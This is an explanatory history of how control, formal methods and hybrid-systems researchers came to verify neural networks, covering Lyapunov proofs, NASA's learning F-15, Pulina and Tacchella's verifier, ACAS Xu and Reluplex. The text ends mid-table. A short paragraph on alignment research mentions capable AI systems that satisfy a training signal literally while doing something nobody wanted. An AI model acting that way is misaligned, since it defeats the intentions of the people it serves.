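# How control and formal methods researchers came to study neural network safety

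## What do control engineers and formal methods researchers mean by safety?

Neural network verification is a field of engineering and computer science whose researchers try to prove mathematically that systems containing neural networks behave safely. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers want to use these programs in aircraft, cars and robots. A proof covers every situation that its assumptions allow, not only the ones somebody tested. Scattered work on the problem began in the 1990s, and many researchers have worked on it since about 2017.

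Many of these researchers came from three older communities that mean slightly different things by "safe". Control engineers ask whether a machine that continually corrects itself will stay stable. Researchers in formal methods, the part of computer science that deals with proofs about programs, ask whether a program can ever violate its specification. Hybrid systems researchers ask both questions about machines in which software controls something physical.

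### Feedback and stability

Control engineers use the word "plant" for the physical system they want to control, such as an aircraft, a boiler or a car. A controller measures the plant, compares the measurement with what the operator wants, and acts on the plant, which changes the next measurement. This is called feedback. The plant and its controller together form a closed loop. Engineers use the term "open loop" when they examine the controller alone, without feedback from the plant.

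Cruise control uses feedback to hold a car's speed on a hill, opening the throttle as the car slows. But a controller that reacts too strongly or too late can turn a small error into a growing oscillation. So engineers first check whether a system is stable, meaning that if it starts near its resting point, it stays near it. If it also returns to that point over time, they call it asymptotically stable.

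Suppose a plant's state is a single number x, its distance from where it should be, and that it obeys dx/dt = x + u, where u is the controller's push. With no push, the distance grows exponentially. If the controller applies u = −2x, the closed loop obeys dx/dt = x − 2x = −x, and the distance shrinks towards zero. The controller alone is not enough to predict this, because the same rule fails on a plant that responds to pushes in the opposite direction. If that plant obeys dx/dt = x − u, the closed loop obeys dx/dt = 3x, and the distance grows at three times the exponential rate it would with no controller.

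To prove stability without solving the equation of motion, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. This is a function V of the state that behaves like stored energy: it is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. If V strictly decreases everywhere except at the resting point, then nearby states must converge to that point. For dx/dt = −x, the choice V = x² works, because

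$$\frac{dV}{dt} = 2x \cdot \frac{dx}{dt} = 2x \cdot (-x) = -2x^2,$$

which is negative for every x other than zero. The same function also confines the system. If x starts between −1 and 1, V starts at no more than 1 and can't rise, so x never leaves that range.

In this example one could solve the equation. Nobody can do that for most nonlinear systems, so a Lyapunov function is very useful, though finding one may take luck or ingenuity. Engineers call such a function a certificate because once somebody has proposed it, others can check its properties and accept the conclusion, however it was found. The conclusion is about an equation, and Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, a tutorial for control engineers, points out that there is usually a gap between the model used to design a controller and the machine that people deploy.

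### Specifications and proofs

Formal methods have a different origin. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts their history with Alan Turing, who in 1949 proved by hand that a small program always stops and always computes the factorial of its input. A year earlier, Turing had also described "unorganized machines", a very simple kind of neural network. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) dates the first systematic methods to the late 1960s, when Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Peter Naur developed logics for reasoning about programs.

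In this tradition, a program is safe or unsafe only relative to a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Specifications in Hoare's style have a precondition, which describes the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the acceptable results. In Albarghouthi's example, a program that computes x + 1 must return at most 1 whenever x is at most 0.1. The program fails on the input 0.1, which gives 1.1. An input like this, which meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition, is called a counterexample. Safety properties are specifications that require a program never to reach a bad state, where "bad" depends on the task. A system can meet most of them by doing nothing, as a parked car does.

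Rice's theorem, a result in logic, rules out a tool that decides correctness exactly for every program. Anyone who builds a verifier therefore has to compromise, and researchers describe the compromise in terms of soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a tool that always answers "don't know" is sound. Usage varies a little: *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine, whereas Urban and Miné call an error wrongly reported in a correct program a false alarm and count it against completeness. Some tools also reason about exact real numbers while the computer works with rounded ones, so their proofs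 may not hold for the computer's actual calculations.

Two families of tools from this tradition matter later. The first is the SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. To prove a property, one gives the solver constraints that describe a violation. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, a program computes y = 2x + 1, and the claim is that y never exceeds 4. The solver receives the constraints 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = 2x + 1 and y > 4. If it finds values that satisfy all three, those values are a counterexample. Here no such values exist, because y is at most 3, so the claim is proved. Urban and Miné cite a report from the avionics industry in which an SMT solver automatically proved 95% of the proof obligations for some flight software and engineers had to help with the rest.

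Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s, runs a program on sets of values instead of single ones. The simplest sets are intervals. If x lies between 0 and 10, the analysis can conclude in one step that x + 1 lies between 1 and 11, which covers infinitely many inputs. But intervals lose detail. If the program computes y = x − x and then divides by y + 5, the true divisor is always 5. An interval analysis keeps only the range of x, so it concludes that y lies between −10 and 10 and warns of a possible division by zero. The method may include behaviours that can't happen, but it never omits one that can. False alarms become rare with better shapes than intervals. According to Urban and Miné, Astrée, an analyser that engineers use on avionics code, handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms.

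Researchers present much of this work at the annual conference on Computer-Aided Verification (CAV). By CAV's account, it began as a workshop in Grenoble in 1989, became a conference under Edmund Clarke, Robert Kurshan, Amir Pnueli and Joseph Sifakis, and has met every year since 1990. Clarke and Sifakis had each invented model checking in the 1980s, working with different colleagues. A model checker explores every state of a finite model of a system to see whether any violates the specification.

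### Hybrid systems: a thermostat

A finite model is inadequate for a heated room, because the temperature varies continuously while the heater is either on or off. Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* defines a hybrid system as one with both discrete and continuous components, and its first example is a thermostat. The room starts at 20 degrees with the heater off, and the temperature x falls according to dx/dt = −0.1x. The heater may switch on once the temperature is below 19 and must switch on by the time it reaches 18. With the heater on, the temperature follows dx/dt = 5 − 0.1x. The heater may switch off once the temperature is above 21 and must switch off by the time it reaches 22.

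A control engineer who looked at each mode separately would find both stable, with the first settling at 0 degrees and the second at 50. Switching between them keeps the room comfortable, but the combined system never settles. It is still safe if safety means staying out of bad states.

The proof consists of computing the reachable set, which is every state the system can reach from its starting point. *HyTech*, by Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi, describes an early program that does this. The program starts with the initial states, adds every state the system can reach by one stretch of continuous motion or one switch, and repeats until no new states appear. For the thermostat, cooling from 20 adds all temperatures down to 18 with the heater off. Switching the heater on adds the temperatures from 18 to 19 with the heater on, and heating extends these to 22. Switching off and cooling again adds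 the range from 20 to 22 with the heater off. The next round adds nothing. No reachable state lies below 18 or above 22, so a specification that forbids temperatures under 15 holds for all time. If the reachable set had included a forbidden state, the program would have printed the sequence of events leading to it, which is the hybrid counterpart of a counterexample.

Requirements can also concern the past. For a similar thermostat, Henzinger and colleagues wanted the heater to run for less than two-thirds of the first hour. They added a clock and a stopwatch to the model and classified any state as unsafe if the clock shows 60 minutes and the stopwatch shows 40 or more. A serious weakness of the method, which they acknowledge, is that the rounds of adding states may never end for many hybrid systems.

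It took deliberate effort to form a community from people with such different training. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists workshops under *International Conference on Hybrid Systems* from 1991 onwards, the first in Ithaca, New York. The announcement for HART'97, the *International Workshop on Hybrid and Real-Time Systems* held in Grenoble in March 1997, noted that computer scientists and control theorists "speak largely different languages". The opening morning included tutorials by Pnueli on verification and Zvi Artstein on the Lyapunov method. The first workshop called Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control (HSCC) met in Berkeley on 13–15 April 1998. Its proceedings, which Henzinger and Sastry (1998) edited as *Hybrid Systems*, contain 27 papers out of 55 submissions. HSCC has since given one of its test-of-time awards to a 2004 paper by Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie on barrier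 certificates, functions used to prove safety roughly as Lyapunov functions are used to prove stability. Neural networks are now a regular topic at HSCC, and the 2026 edition in Saint-Malo, HSCC/ICCPS, held jointly with a conference on cyber-physical systems, has a track on "AI-enabled autonomy".

### A neural network as an object of proof

Written out as mathematics, a basic neural network is surprisingly plain. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, the weights, and adds constants. Between layers the network applies a simple nonlinear function to every value, very often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. With one intermediate layer the whole network is

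$$N(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where training has chosen the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. Deeper networks repeat the pattern.

The question for a verifier then has the same form as Hoare's. Given a network N, a precondition φ on its inputs and a postcondition ψ on its outputs, is it true that

$$\text{for every } x:\quad \text{if } x \text{ satisfies } \varphi, \text{ then } N(x) \text{ satisfies } \psi\,?$$

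The verifier must either prove that the network satisfies a property or produce a counterexample. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem this way and adopts a convention from logic solvers that confuses newcomers. The solver searches for a violation, so "SAT" (satisfiable) means one exists and the property fails, while "UNSAT" means the property holds.

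A very small network will serve as an example in later sections:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

The network has one input, two ReLUs and one output. At x = 0.6, the first ReLU gives 0.6 and the second gives 0. At x = −0.6, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.6. The network therefore computes the absolute value of x, although nothing in it is labelled that way. The property to check is that the output y never exceeds 1.5, which is true because y can't exceed 1. A person can see this as soon as they recognise the absolute value, but a verifier has to derive it from the weights.

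If we change the property to "y never exceeds 0.99", it becomes false, but only for inputs within 0.01 of either end of the range, which make up 1% of it. A hundred random tests would miss all of these inputs more than a third of the time. Adversarial attacks are programs that search more cleverly for a violating input, but Brix and colleagues point out that even when an attack fails to find one, this doesn't prove that the property holds.

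Neural networks are easier to analyse than ordinary software in one way. Albarghouthi observes that their graphs contain no real loops, so the analyst knows in advance how many steps a computation will take. An exact answer is always possible in principle for ReLU networks, but the number of cases can be too large to check. Each ReLU either passes or blocks its input, so n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations.

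The deeper problem is the lack of a specification. Turing could prove the factorial program correct because mathematicians had already defined the factorial, but nobody has a comparable definition of "picture of a cat". As Albarghouthi says, people turn to deep learning for exactly the tasks they can't define. The rules that a trained network follows aren't written down either. An engineer who finds a fault in conventional code can usually find the line responsible and read what its author meant, whereas a network's weights are a long list of numbers that nobody wrote, and no individual weight has to represent anything.

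Verification researchers give up on proving full correctness and instead check particular properties that somebody can write down. The most studied is local robustness, the property that a network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of a given one. It is popular partly because specifying it takes no knowledge of the task. An image classifier, for example, only has to give slightly altered copies of a picture the same label as the original, so it can be robust even if that label is wrong. More informative properties require expertise. For ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, somebody who understands the task has to specify which advice is unacceptable in which situation, and may still miss cases. Albarghouthi, like others in the field, concludes that "specification is harder than verification".

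Alignment research, the other field called AI safety, deals with that difficulty more directly. It aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, even when nobody can write the intention down exactly. Alignment researchers worry in particular about capable systems that follow an instruction literally or satisfy a training signal while doing something no one wanted.

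## What did engineers do about neural networks before deep learning?

Control engineers were the first engineers to need proofs about neural networks. They wanted controllers that would keep learning while the machine was running, which made proofs especially hard to get. An ordinary controller has fixed settings that suit one system. If a control surface jams or part of a wing breaks off, the aircraft responds differently, and the old settings may no longer keep it stable. An adaptive controller changes its own settings during operation. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) traces the idea to autopilot research in the early 1950s and adds that work declined after the crash of an X-15, an experimental rocket plane.

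Neural networks gave engineers a new tool for adaptive control. In 1990 Kumpati Narendra and Kannan Parthasarathy of Yale published simulations in which networks learned to model and control nonlinear plants. A large enough network can approximate almost any continuous function, so the engineer doesn't have to know the form of the plant's equations. Narendra and Parthasarathy trained the networks by backpropagation, the standard method, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation alone doesn't guarantee that the closed loop stays stable while the weights are changing.

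### Deriving the learning rule from the proof

Other researchers started from a Lyapunov function and worked backwards to a training rule. A plant with one unknown number is enough to show how. Suppose dx/dt = θx + u, where θ is fixed but the engineer doesn't know it. The controller applies u = −x − wx, where w is a learned weight that ought to cancel θ. The closed loop then obeys dx/dt = −x + (θ − w)x. As a Lyapunov function, take V = x² + (θ − w)², which counts both the control error and the error in the weight. Its rate of change is

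$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -2x^2 + 2(\theta - w)\left(x^2 - \frac{dw}{dt}\right).$$

The second term could be positive, and nobody can check because θ is unknown. But if the weight changes at the rate dw/dt = x², the term is zero for any θ. dV/dt is then −2x², so V never rises and x shrinks to zero. The same derivation works for a network, where many weights multiply many functions of the state.

The proof assumes that some setting of the weights cancels the unknown part of the plant exactly, but a real network leaves some error. It also assumes that the engineer knows which way the plant responds to a push, and that the push acts at once and at full strength, which no real control surface does. Finally, it assumes there is no outside disturbance. In the example, dw/dt is never negative, so if a steady wind keeps x away from zero, w grows forever. Designers therefore add a term that pulls the weights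 back towards zero, and accept the weaker conclusion that the error stays within some bound.

In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification*, a NASA overview of learning systems in aerospace, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't give the size of the bound or the time needed to reach it. Both numbers matter a great deal because, by their estimate, a learning system must become useful within a few seconds to fly an aircraft.

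### NASA's learning F-15

In May 1983 an Israeli F-15 lost almost all of its right wing in a collision during a training exercise, and its pilot landed it at roughly twice the usual speed. As Tomayko recounts in *The Story of Self-Repairing Flight Control Systems*, the incident led the US Air Force and NASA to ask whether software could make a damaged aircraft controllable. Their first system, which had no neural network, flew in 1989 and 1990 and detected failed control surfaces only 61% of the time.

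Engineers at McDonnell Douglas, the aircraft's maker, then replaced the system's large tables of aerodynamic data with a trained network, which cut the amount of software by a factor of nearly 40. NASA was cautious about using it. In 1996 the network flew with its outputs recorded but disconnected from the controls. In March and April 1999 it helped control the aircraft on 15 flights, at speeds up to Mach 1.3, with weights fixed before take-off.

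The next version, part of the Intelligent Flight Control System programme, flew on the same aircraft, a heavily modified NF-15B, and learned during flight. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes how it worked. A reference model turned the pilot's stick and pedal movements into the response that a healthy aircraft should give. Another program worked backwards from that response to the control-surface positions that should produce it. Damage made this calculation wrong, and an ordinary feedback controller corrected part of the error. The network learned the pattern in the errors and added a further correction. It was very simple by later standards, a weighted sum of products of its inputs, and its learning rule included a term to keep the weights small. To test it, the pilot could select a simulated failure,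 such as locking the left half of the tail at a fixed angle.

Verification was one of the project's aims from early on. Broderick's *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation* (1997) reports that NASA's Dryden centre needed a way to evaluate a neural flight controller before flying it, and proposes extending the agency's standard software procedures. Burken and Larson write that one objective of the learning version was to gain experience with verifying "flight critical neural network software".

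Stability analysis was of limited help. Larson and colleagues state that a Lyapunov proof guarantees bounded errors and bounded weights. But a few months earlier, Burken and Larson had told a conference that the project's attempt to use Lyapunov methods for verification "was not conclusive". Both statements could be true if the proof covered the idealised equations and the team couldn't extend it to the aircraft, but neither document explains the difference.

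The team based its safety case on limits instead. The network ran on a computer with no backup, so the engineers assumed that it might at any moment send a "hardover", a command that quickly drives a control surface to an extreme and holds it there. Their first safeguard switched the network off once the aircraft exceeded fixed limits. The pilots had asked for a vertical disturbance of no more than 2 g, but in simulation the safeguard acted at 6 g and momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

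So the engineers built a "floating limiter", which surrounds the network's command with a slowly moving window. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the hardware allows, but a command that keeps moving in one direction soon reaches the edge. The limiter then slows the command and signals the network to stop learning. If the command keeps pressing against the edge for more than 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the conventional controller takes over. With the limiter, the peak in the same simulated hardover fell to about 2.3 g.

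The team also simulated the loads on the airframe, inserting a hardover at every half-second of each test manoeuvre, which meant 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre. If any run took the load above 80% of the design limit, they didn't fly that test unless further analysis cleared it. In one simulation, a hardover without the limiter produced more than twice the design load on the forward fuselage.

Burken and Larson concluded that they had verified the system by limiting the size of the network's commands. This approach doesn't require understanding the network, and is related to what engineers now call run-time assurance. The limits would have protected the aircraft equally well if the network had learned nothing, so they are not evidence that the learning was correct or useful.

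NASA researchers Gupta, Guenther and colleagues tried to judge the learning separately by building a monitor that estimates how uncertain the network's output is. In a simulated failure of the canards, the small wings ahead of the main ones, the uncertainty rose sharply and then shrank as the network adapted. Their simulations also showed that the network clearly reduced the aircraft's lurch after some canard failures but made essentially no difference after others.

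The flights were better evidence for the simulator than for the network. Larson and colleagues compared flight with simulation for a tail surface that locked 7.5 seconds into a manoeuvre, and the aircraft's motion matched the prediction very well. The network's yaw command didn't match, but it was very small. The floating limiter switched the network off 14 times during the programme. The network may not have misbehaved each time, because in simulation the limiter had sometimes been too strict and tripped within moments of engagement.

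### Certification, and the case for fixed networks

An experimental aircraft can fly with a pilot ready to take over, but an airliner's software must be certified. According to Jacklin and colleagues, DO-178B, the standard at the time, required software to behave in service as it had during testing and gave no explicit guidance for adaptive systems. In *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, Kuper (2016) quotes a 2003 survey that concluded that neural networks "do not fit into the current paradigms of software development and certification".

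According to Jacklin and colleagues, the hard part with adaptive software is showing that learning settles on a good answer, fast enough, from whatever state the aircraft is in. Engineers can't arrange a standard starting state, because the system may have to restart in mid-flight. People sometimes mistakenly blamed non-determinism instead. Tomayko, for example, calls neural networks non-deterministic and writes that the same inputs may give different outputs. That can happen if the weights have changed in between, but Jacklin and colleagues cite the reply that adaptive software will do the same thing if it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs.

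None of this applies to a network that has stopped learning. Radoslaw Zakrzewski, an engineer at the aerospace supplier Goodrich, published a method for verifying such networks in 2001. A patent on the method, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, argues that a fixed network is just a way of computing a function, like a look-up table, and should be no harder to certify. (A look-up table stores values at grid points, and the program interpolates between them.) The European version, *EP 1250648 B1* (2003), dates the first application to December 1999 and uses aircraft fuel gauges as its example.

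The method combines testing with a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast the network's output can change. The small network from the previous section computes the absolute value of x for inputs between −1 and 1. Each of its two ReLUs changes by at most as much as its input, so the network's output changes by at most twice as much as x. With 21 test inputs spaced 0.1 apart, every input in that range is within 0.05 of a tested one, so its output is within 0.1 of a tested output. The largest tested output is 1, so the output never exceeds 1.1, which proves the property that it never exceeds 1.5.

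Zakrzewski compared a network with the table it replaces, using the growth rates of both functions to bound the error between test points. *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator* (Zakrzewski, 2002) extended the method to networks that estimate a quantity from data, with no table to copy. These are proofs about trained networks, but the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A spacing that requires 21 tests for one input requires about 86 million for six.

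### Pulina and Tacchella's verifier

In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella, two researchers from Genoa, presented *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* at the CAV conference. They believed that nobody had formally verified this kind of machine learning before. They later acknowledged Zakrzewski's earlier work, but their paper was the first to use an automatic solver and let false alarms guide the search.

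Their network predicted the position of an industrial robot's hand along one axis from the angles of its six joints. It had three hidden neurons, and they trained it on 141 examples from a simulator. In every example the hand was within 0.35 metres of the centre. They set out to prove that the network's prediction would also stay within that range for every allowed combination of angles.

Each hidden neuron applied a smooth S-shaped function,

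$$\sigma(r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-r}},$$

which rises from 0 to 1. No algorithm can settle every question about formulas that contain functions of this kind, so Pulina and Tacchella replaced the curve with a staircase of boxes. The curve's slope is never more than 1/4, so over a stretch of width p it can rise by at most p/4. They cut the horizontal axis into pieces of width p and enclosed the curve over each piece in a box of height p/4. With p = 0.5, for example, any input from 0 to 0.5 gives an output somewhere between 0.5 and 0.625. The true range is 0.5 to about 0.622, so the box contains every real behaviour and a few impossible ones. This is abstract interpretation with intervals, applied to a neuron.

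The boxes turn the network into a combination of simple linear constraints. A program called NeVer passed these to HySAT, a solver built for hybrid systems, along with a constraint that the output leaves the safe range. If HySAT found no solution, the real network was safe, because the boxes cover everything it can do. If HySAT found a solution, NeVer ran the real network on an input from the middle of it. If the real output also left the range, the network was unsafe. Otherwise the alarm was false, and NeVer divided p by 1.1, which made the boxes slightly smaller, and tried again.

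The network failed the test, as the narrowest range that NeVer could prove was 0.575 metres either side of the centre, 64% wider than Pulina and Tacchella wanted. Proving it took 11 rounds and about six seconds. Ordinary testing had given little warning, because the network's typical error on examples outside its training data was 0.024 metres, which they thought most users would find very satisfactory. Yet one false alarm led them to a set of joint angles for which the network predicted 0.484 metres and the simulator gave 0.17.

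They then added such inputs to the training data, with the correct answers from the simulator. One extra example brought the provable range down to 0.4 metres, and a second brought it to 0.355. Randomly chosen examples helped much less. An automatic version, which used the network's own answers because real users may have no simulator, reached 0.45 metres. Retraining was not guaranteed to help, and afterwards NeVer sometimes could no longer prove a bound it had proved before.

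HySAT took far longer at higher precision. For one easy property, it needed 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. Kuper objected that the network was tiny, that ordinary geometry gives the hand's position without any learning, and that a programmer can keep an output in range by clipping it. The last objection is only partly right, because clipping would have turned the prediction of 0.484 into 0.35, still far from 0.17, and nobody would have noticed the fault.

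### Six quiet years

Little followed until about 2016, when Kuper looked for work on verifying neural networks and found the 2010 paper first. The best-documented reason is the amount of computation required. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018), a survey that Pulina and Tacchella helped to write, reports that the pair's follow-up work ran into the limits of SMT solvers even on shallow networks. The survey also notes that engineers mostly kept networks out of safety-critical systems because they had no effective way to guarantee correct behaviour. It attributes the revival to the discovery, published in 2014 and 2015, that tiny changes to an input can make an accurate network give a wrong answer.

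Other explanations are plausible, but they are guesses. NASA's limiter may have reduced the pressure to analyze the network itself, since it protected the aircraft whatever the network did. Machine learning researchers had little reason to read a verification paper about three neurons. The S-shaped function may also have held the work back, because it forced Pulina and Tacchella to approximate. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so a solver can represent it exactly, as the verifier Reluplex did in 2017.

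## Why did the field form around 2017?

ReLUs made exact verification possible, but didn't by themselves give anyone a reason to attempt it. Between October 2016 and May 2017, groups in Oxford, Stanford and Bremen each posted a method for verifying deep networks. People usually explain the timing by four developments. The discovery of adversarial examples and the spread of deep learning into self-driving cars made verification look urgent, and a practical problem in aviation gave researchers something precise to prove. There is only weak evidence that the fourth, new funding, started the field.

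### Adversarial examples, cars and money

In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues posted a paper showing that a change too small for a person to notice can make an accurate image classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. To see how this can happen, suppose a network's score for "bird" is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by either 1 or −1. An attacker who changes every pixel by only 0.001, upwards where the multiplier is 1 and downwards where it is −1, raises the score by 10. Real networks aren't linear, but many behave almost linearly when the input changes only slightly.

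Adversarial examples meant that good test results couldn't rule out failures on images almost identical to the tested ones. They also gave verification researchers a natural property to check, local robustness. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016), from Oxford, starts from adversarial examples and their danger for self-driving cars. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), from Stanford, cites Szegedy's discovery of them on its first page.

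Adversarial examples don't quite explain why the field formed when it did, though. Almost three years passed between Szegedy's paper and the first of the three verifiers. In the Bremen paper, *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), Ehlers mentions adversarial inputs only when describing other people's work. The paper begins with the lack of specifications for learned tasks and gives obstacle detection in self-driving cars as a safety-critical example.

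All of these accounts mention cars, and that explanation fits the timing better. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which came out months before any of the three verifiers, gives self-driving cars as its example of a system that ought to be verifiable. Katz and colleagues cite a 2016 technical report on end-to-end learning for self-driving cars. Stated motives are only moderate evidence, because researchers write introductions partly to persuade reviewers that a problem matters, but here several groups gave the same reason at about the same time.

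Intel paid for part of the Stanford work, and a British government grant for research on mobile autonomy supported the Oxford group. Nothing in either paper suggests that a new funding programme prompted the work. DARPA, the US military's research agency, opened its Assured Autonomy programme only after all three papers were online.

Experienced verification researchers turned to neural networks once the networks looked both dangerous and tractable to verify. Clark Barrett of the Stanford group and Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley had helped write a standard handbook chapter on SMT solvers in 2009. Shankar Sastry, who co-wrote a 2016 agenda for the field with Seshia, had co-edited the first HSCC proceedings.

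### A two-gigabyte table

Large airliners carry a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. Engineers have been developing a successor family called ACAS X, which includes ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers treated an encounter between two aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty. They used a computer to score every possible action in every situation and stored the scores in a table.

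*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table used to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Seven numbers define each situation: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advice. The table covers 120 million combinations of these numbers and holds five scores for each, one for "clear of conflict" and one for each of four turns, left or right at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong).

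The table holds 600 million numbers and takes up more than two gigabytes, even after the designers thinned it to 1/180 of its original size. Certified aircraft computers couldn't hold it, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimated that anything under 120 megabytes would fit.

They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. It needed only 2.4 megabytes, and its preferred advice differed from the table's in about 2% of the listed situations. But computing an answer took 50 times as long as looking one up. So they trained 45 small networks instead, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to lost vertical separation. Only one has to run for any given situation, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

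Julian and colleagues tested the 45 networks in 10 million simulated encounters. At first the networks allowed about 25% more near mid-air collisions than the table did. After two changes to the training, the rate fell to just below the table's, although the networks still reversed their turning advice more often. Julian and colleagues acknowledged that simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and pointed to Reluplex as a possible remedy.

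These networks were close to ideal for verification. Each had only 300 ReLUs. Every input was a physical quantity, so an engineer could write "if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn" as a few inequalities. When a network gave odd advice, engineers could compare it with the original table.

It also mattered that Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who had built the networks, worked with the verification researchers at Stanford and helped write the Reluplex paper. A Federal Aviation Administration official commented on the paper. The networks later became a standard competition benchmark.

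### How Reluplex works

Reluplex extends the simplex method, which George Dantzig developed in the 1940s for planning problems. Simplex works on linear equations whose variables each have a lower and an upper limit. It starts from values that satisfy the equations, usually all zeros, even if some of them break their limits. It then moves one out-of-range variable back within its limits. The equations force other variables to change too, which may push some of them outside their limits, so the method repeats the step until every variable is within its limits and it has a solution. If a variable is outside its limits and none of the variables it depends on can move to bring it back, no solution exists.

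A ReLU is not linear, so simplex can't represent it directly. One could split every ReLU into two cases, "on" (the output equals the input) and "off" (the output is zero), and run simplex on each of up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues instead gave each ReLU two variables, b for the value going in and f for the value coming out, and allowed them to disagree for a while. The search then goes as follows:

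1. Use simplex to bring every variable within its limits.
2. Look for a ReLU whose f is not equal to max(0, b). If there is none, the values describe a real computation of the network, and the search has found a violation.
3. Otherwise, repair that ReLU by changing b or f to match the other. This may push some variable outside its limits, so go back to step 1.
4. If the same ReLU has already needed five repairs, stop repairing it and split it into its two cases.

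The absolute-value network from the first section shows both a lucky search and an unlucky one. Its equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. Katz and colleagues use the same equations in a worked example to ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1.

All variables start at zero. The output y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. Since y = f₁ + f₂ no longer holds, it raises f₁ to 0.5 as well. Now the first ReLU is wrong, because its input b₁ is 0 and its output f₁ is 0.5. Reluplex repairs it by raising b₁ to 0.5, which forces x to 0.5 and b₂ to −0.5. The second ReLU correctly gives 0 for a negative input. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found a solution, x = 0.5, without splitting a ReLU.

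It is harder to show that no answer exists. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the question is whether y can reach 1.5. Repairs can now go round in circles. A large f₁ pulls x up to its limit of 1, where the first ReLU can supply only 1. The second must supply the missing 0.5, which pulls x below zero and switches the first one off. After enough of this, Reluplex splits the first ReLU:

- **On:** x ≥ 0 and f₁ = x. Then −x is not positive, so f₂ = 0 and y = x, which is at most 1.
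- **Off:** x ≤ 0 and f₁ = 0. Then f₂ = −x and y = −x, which is again at most 1.

Neither case reaches 1.5, so the property holds. Two ReLUs have four on/off combinations, but one split was enough here because settling the first ReLU also settled the second.

Reluplex tightens the limits on the variables as it searches. A ReLU whose input can no longer be negative must be on, so the program doesn't need to split the search into on and off cases for it. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs settled all the rest. When two limits contradict each other, the program can trace the contradiction to an earlier split and undo everything after it at once.

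Katz and colleagues proved that the method is sound and complete, but the proof doesn't fully cover their program, which used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. The program measured the accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 exchanges of variables in the equations, and rebuilt the equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They say these checks increase confidence but don't guarantee soundness.

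### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit on each. Two SMT solvers solved none and two others solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. All eight problems had a solution, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tools prove that no solution exists.

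For the main experiment, Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and searched for violations of each. The table gives the total hours for the networks on which Reluplex finished.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23.0 |
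| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
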